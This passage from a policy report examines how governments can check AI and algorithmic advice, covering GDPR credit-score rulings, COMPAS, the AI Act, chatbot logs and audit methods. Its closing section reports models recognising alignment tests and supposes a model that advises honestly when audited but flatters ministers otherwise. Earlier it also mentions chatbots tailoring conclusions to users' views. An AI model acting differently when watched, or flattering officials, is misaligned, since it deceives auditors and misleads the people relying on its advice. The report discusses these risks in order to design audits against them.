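| Narrow mandates | The OBR doesn't offer parties policy ideas, as the CPB does | Estimates can still shape policy |
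| Published methods | The Yale Budget Lab reused CBO code | No clear case of outsiders changing a score |
| Appointment veto | MPs approved Haskel | Approval doesn't test the veto |

Whether even reviews "worked" depends on how success is defined. The OBR clearly changed its methods after finding errors, but it will take years to learn whether its forecasts have improved. Its mixed record compared with the Treasury's is hard to interpret. Hughes argued that the OBR had faced much larger economic shocks, including the pandemic. Members of the Treasury Committee could reasonably reply that the OBR was meant to be more accurate than the Treasury and hadn't been in years four and five.

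The Resolution Foundation estimates that independent fiscal bodies save Britain between £37 billion and £55 billion a year in borrowing costs. It applied the results of academic studies to Britain's current debt. Countries that create such bodies may also be more careful with money in other ways, which makes the bodies' effect hard to isolate. The estimate also can't show which of the checks lenders value.

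### What the checks would require of an AI advisor

Publishing an AI advisor's methods would be of little use if the supplier could change the model the next day. Legislators would need a copy of the model that stays the same while they rely on it, along with its instructions and the data it used. An outsider could then rerun an estimate, or change one assumption to see how much it mattered. The CBO similarly bases its cost estimates, typically, on the economic projections from one spring baseline.

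A frozen model would become out of date, so the legislature would have to replace it from time to time. Before each replacement, it could run the old and new models on the previous year's bills. If the new model's estimates were 10% higher, legislators would find out before the change blocked any bills.

To check an AI advisor's forecasts against outcomes, someone would have to log each one before the result was known. The log would need the exact question, the date, the model version and the answer. It would also have to include private requests and answers nobody used. Otherwise an office could ask the same question ten times and keep only the answer it liked. For a ten-year cost estimate, the log could include predictions that people can check sooner, such as how many families will claim a new benefit in its first year.

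A rival estimate would need to come from human analysts or from a system that makes different mistakes, not from another product running on the same model.

An AI advisor would be harder to keep to a narrow mandate than the CBO is, because the same system could estimate a bill's cost and then recommend a different bill to anyone who asked. The legislature would have to limit what the official version could answer, although members could still ask another chatbot. The legislature could also publish the AI's estimates for information only and keep them out of any rule that requires extra votes.

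Finally, a named person would have to answer for the estimates. Legislators should be able to question that person in public, and the person would need the power to correct or withdraw an estimate. A supplier's contract manager couldn't do this job. The appointment veto would have to cover the model too, because a government that disliked the advice could otherwise replace the model and keep the official. When the OBR's website failed, MPs knew who was responsible, and Hughes came before them in February to explain the office's response.

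## Checks on algorithmic advice

European law can treat an algorithm's advice as a decision if the organisation that receives it nearly always follows it. This protects individuals, such as loan applicants, but doesn't cover policy advice to ministers or legislators. Most of the available checks on policy advice are voluntary, and researchers have tested few of them.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

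SCHUFA, a German company, predicts whether people will repay their debts and supplies these scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named in court only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase the data she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

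Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the restriction could apply to a score when someone else made the final decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was automated. The effect on the applicant was significant because, according to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

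The Court also worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court closed the gap by placing legal duties on the advisor.

A score that counts as an automated decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scores.

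The Court's test resembles the test for de facto authority, because "in almost all cases" describes a very low override rate. By that standard, the profiles that Polish job counsellors almost never changed would probably count as decisions, while Kentucky's bail recommendations would not. But the Court didn't specify how low the override rate must be or ask how often banks would have refused the same people without a score.

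### Explanations and proof

In a later case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU held that such a customer is entitled to an explanation he can use to understand and challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. A better explanation might tell him how different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the regulator or a court, which decides how much he may see.

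Regulators have begun to enforce these rulings. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for use in automated decisions without their consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

But people must show that a score affected an actual decision. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned a ruling that a man was owed an explanation of his credit score, which a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had reasoned that such scores were a decisive factor for the credit agency's customers. The higher court found that nobody had established that the company made a particular decision about him, or that the score had largely determined it.

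This makes the rule harder to use against agenda-setting. People who don't apply for a loan because they expect a low score have no refusal to challenge.

The EU may still change Article 22. The European Commission proposed amending it in its Digital Omnibus package, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft from the member states appeared to drop those changes. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament come next.

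### The Austrian job-centre algorithm

Austrian courts have applied the SCHUFA ruling to a tool that advised public officials. The country's employment service developed the tool, called AMAS, to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work from details such as age, gender, education, health and caring responsibilities. AMAS sorted jobseekers into high, medium and low groups so that counsellors could concentrate on the middle group, where help was likely to make the most difference.

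According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), counsellors would have had to use the system from January 2021, but they kept the final say over each person's group. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. A lower court lifted the ban that December on the grounds that the counsellors made the decisions.

Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the higher court sent the case back. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) explains that neither the counsellors' right to decide nor instructions not to accept the score unquestioningly prevented it from counting as an automated decision, because it might still determine the outcome in practice.

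The lower court approved the system again in September 2025. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says the court found that counsellors kept full authority to override the system using other information. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* adds that the counsellors were trained, could correct the values and always interviewed the jobseeker first.

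These safeguards look weaker given that counsellors in Poland had similar powers but rarely used them. The ban took effect before the Austrian system became compulsory, so the court had no data on how often counsellors overrode it in routine use and had to judge it largely by its design.

The employment service's court victory had no practical effect. The service had already deleted the system's data, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* describes the project as "definitively dead".

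### A risk score in an American sentence

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a more permissive approach. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in, and he pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool, rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

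Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret. The court upheld the sentence. It said judges could consider a COMPAS score but couldn't use it to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. They also had to give other reasons that supported the sentence on their own.

The court also required reports containing the scores to carry written warnings to judges, including that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

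The CJEU looked at how lenders usually responded to low scores, whereas the Wisconsin court relied on one judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. If this was true, the score had no authority over the sentence, but nobody could check, and the judge himself may not have known. The randomised bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how researchers can measure a score's influence without relying on judges' accounts.

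A warning to be careful doesn't give a judge any means of checking the score. The two courts also differed over secrecy. The Wisconsin court accepted that the judge couldn't see how the tool weighted its factors, while the CJEU requires a company to reveal such information at least to a regulator or court.

### Current duties of human review

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

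These duties aren't in force yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses, including credit scoring and eligibility for benefits. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). It did so partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) says that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly bought time.

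The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers tools that help judges apply the law and tools meant to influence how people vote in elections. The list doesn't cover a chatbot that recommends a policy to a minister or estimates a bill's cost for a legislator. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, provided they don't profile people. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the CJEU refused to treat the credit score as mere preparation for a lender's decision.

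Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected, let them contest the decision and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

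*Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, a memorandum issued by the US Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system can qualify even if an official reviews its output. Agencies must test these systems before using them, train the staff who operate them, monitor the results and offer people a way to appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

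The other memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, directs agencies to avoid depending on one supplier when they buy AI and to seek notice before a supplier adds new AI features. This could help an agency that relies on a model for estimates. In December 2025 the OMB also began requiring contracts for language models to include terms on truthful and ideologically neutral answers. This requirement covers models that advise on policy, but it regulates the models' answers and not how much officials rely on them.

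| Rule | When it applies | Main safeguard | Advice to ministers or legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | A score largely determines a significant decision about a person | Explanation and a right to challenge | Not covered |
| *Loomis* | A Wisconsin judge sees a COMPAS score at sentencing | Warnings and independent reasons | Not covered |
| AI Act Article 14 | A system is on the high-risk list, from December 2027 | Design that allows people to override it | Not on the list |
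| British Act of 2025 | No meaningful human involvement in a significant decision about a person | Human intervention on request | Not covered |
| OMB memoranda | A federal agency uses or buys AI | Testing, oversight and contract terms | Partly covers advice to agency heads, but not to Congress |

Legislators wrote most of these rules to protect people from decisions about them as individuals. Someone who is refused benefits knows about the refusal and has a reason to appeal. When a minister drops a policy because of an AI system's estimate, the people the policy would have helped may never learn that it was considered.

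### Whether human oversight helps

Ben Green argued in 2021 that people generally can't oversee algorithms as governments expect. He based this partly on a survey of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. His larger criticism is that such policies legitimise flawed tools without correcting them. A government can answer objections to a tool by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the tool then causes harm, the blame falls on that official instead of the people who chose or designed it.

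Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then be able to review the plan before the agency could go ahead. Under this approach, the Austrian employment service would have had to show through testing that counsellors caught the system's mistakes, but the court did not require this.

One reply is that oversight sometimes works, as when child-welfare staff in Allegheny County resisted some wrong scores. This is compatible with Green's demand for evidence, since a trial could identify where oversight helps.

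Another reply is that people have roles besides correcting errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, argues that they can also explain a decision, take responsibility for it, treat the person affected with respect, or slow the process down. It argues that lawmakers should say which role they want a person to fill and design the job accordingly. A minister who can't check a model's arithmetic can still answer to Parliament for the policy. But this doesn't make the model's estimate more accurate, and the minister may be taking responsibility for a choice that the model in practice determined.

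Government guidance on chatbots often leaves the reviewer's job vague. AlgorithmWatch points out that Britain's *AI Playbook* tells officials to review AI output but assumes they can identify what the AI contributed. German federal guidelines require human oversight but let each authority decide which steps can use AI while keeping the results traceable. An official could comply with such rules by skimming a document and approving it.

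### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long had to supervise agencies that know more than they do and may have different goals. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in the American law governing these agencies. He focuses mainly on using AI to regulate AI, and calls his analysis preliminary.

Under US administrative law, Congress must give an agency a principle to follow and must be very explicit when it lets the agency decide major questions. The agency must give the real reasons for its actions, consider the evidence on record, and let the public comment on proposed rules. A judge who can't tell whether a safety standard is right can still check whether the agency ignored an important objection.

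Public comment and judicial review could constrain AI advice indirectly. If an agency based a regulation on a model's estimate, it could publish the estimate for comment, and a court could examine how the agency had used it. But courts don't review Congress's reasons for passing or dropping a bill in this way, so these procedures do little to constrain advice to legislators.

Requiring reasons is also a weaker check on a language model than on an agency. Caputo notes that agencies are not allowed to invent plausible justifications after the fact. A language model can easily write a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it produced its answer. Caputo suggests that researchers' tools for examining a model's internal workings might eventually give better assurance than we have with human officials.

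### Disclosure and public records

Disclosing that an official used AI takes little effort, but an "AI-assisted" label doesn't show whether the official used a chatbot to correct the spelling or to choose the policy. Officials may also be reluctant to disclose it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported in *The transparency dilemma* (2025) that, across 13 experiments, people trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI. Voluntary disclosure could therefore penalise officials who are honest about using it.

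A record of the conversation is a more useful check. When New Scientist obtained Peter Kyle's ChatGPT questions in 2025, the British government accepted that a minister's chatbot logs could fall under freedom of information law. The test was limited because the questions were mostly harmless and the government refused broader requests. British law also lets departments withhold information about policy development if the public interest favours secrecy, so the logs that would reveal most about an AI's influence on policy may be the hardest to obtain.

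Requests can also fail because a ministry denies that its minister used chatbots in an official role, as Germany's digital ministry did. AlgorithmWatch received a similar answer about the research minister, Dorothee Bär. A government could reduce this problem by requiring ministers to use an official chatbot that saves every conversation about their work. Some would probably use other chatbots on their own phones instead, particularly if they expected the press to publish their questions.

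Releasing the logs confidentially to a parliamentary committee or auditor after a delay might reduce that temptation. Either would need the questions, the model's answers and the final decision to tell whether the advice had affected the decision.

### AlgorithmWatch's guidelines

In June 2026 AlgorithmWatch published *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines by Helming and Marsh for politicians and officials who use chatbots. They tell users to treat every answer as "a first draft that reflects choices you didn't make". Under the guidelines, one named person is responsible for how the chatbot is used in a piece of work. That person keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what they accepted and what alternatives they considered, and a colleague checks the record before the work goes further.

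The guidelines focus on how a chatbot frames a question, which ordinary fact-checking can miss. In their example, an official called Alex is writing a ministerial brief on traffic congestion. The chatbot first recommends charging drivers to enter busy areas. When Alex asks how to limit costs for low-income commuters, it recommends better public transport. Both answers are defensible, but they assume different goals.

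They also suggest a swap test, in which the user changes the stated audience or the source of an argument and sees whether the conclusion changes. This could show whether a chatbot was adapting its conclusions to the user's views, as in AlgorithmWatch's own test. Some official advice on writing prompts tells staff to name the minister they are working for, which may encourage an answer that suits the minister. The swap test could also correct for this.

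The process doesn't fully succeed even in this invented example. Alex's manager praises the record but thinks the chatbot may have had too much influence on the initial shortlist. This problem is realistic, because an official can carefully compare five options without noticing that the chatbot left out a sixth.

No published trial shows whether officials who follow the guidelines make better decisions. Following them also takes time, and officials often use chatbots because they lack time. AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that, without legal requirements, such safeguards may appeal mainly to people who are already diligent. An office could test the guidelines by following them in full for some briefs, preparing others as usual, and asking independent experts what each set missed.

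### Recording a judgment before seeing the advice

In the congestion example, Alex lists the main groups affected and their interests before opening the chatbot, and marks everything added later. The manager can then see what changed after Alex consulted the chatbot. A budget analyst could also write down a rough cost before seeing an AI's estimate. If the analyst's figure was $6 billion, the AI's was $10 billion and the final estimate was $9.8 billion, a reviewer would know to ask what justified the change.

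Experiments suggest that changing when people see an AI's advice can reduce their reliance on it, though not always in a helpful way. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose how to reduce the carbohydrates in meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

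Committing to an answer before seeing an AI's advice may make people more independent, but it can also make them more stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional judgment before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

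Neither experiment involved policy advice, so the effect on officials is uncertain. An auditor could still use the record to see how often advice changes a decision, which can't be learned from an override rate. However, busy officials might write something vague, or look at the AI's answer first and pretend they hadn't.

### Asking several models

An official can also ask several models the same question. This is quick and is most useful when their answers differ, because the differences show the official where to look more closely. Agreement is less informative because models often make the same mistakes.

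Suppose one model misses 100 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions that each have three wrong options, and a second model misses 50 of the same 100. If the two chose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both missed, as in one of Kim and colleagues' tests, the second model would repeat 30 of the first model's errors and contradict the other 70. If the second model instead missed 10% of questions independently of the first and picked its wrong answers at random, it would repeat only about three errors.

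A second model would therefore catch most of the errors in this example, but an official who stopped checking whenever the models agreed would miss ten times as many errors as they would if the models erred independently. Helming and Marsh likewise advise officials to treat similar answers from colleagues who use chatbots as "shared influence" rather than consensus.

### Models that recognise a test

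A newer problem for auditors is that an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as intended. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, during one such evaluation, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

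The model didn't necessarily change its behaviour in 96% of cases. Tests of alignment can also look more artificial than a request to estimate the cost of a bill. But if a model gave balanced advice whenever it detected an audit and flattered ministers otherwise, a good audit result would be misleading.

Auditors can make their tests look more like ordinary work, for example by sending them through an official's usual account with real documents attached. If an office keeps complete logs, auditors can also pick past conversations at random and ask human analysts to redo the work without seeing the model's answers. The model can't have detected this test, because the auditors chose the conversations only after they had ended.
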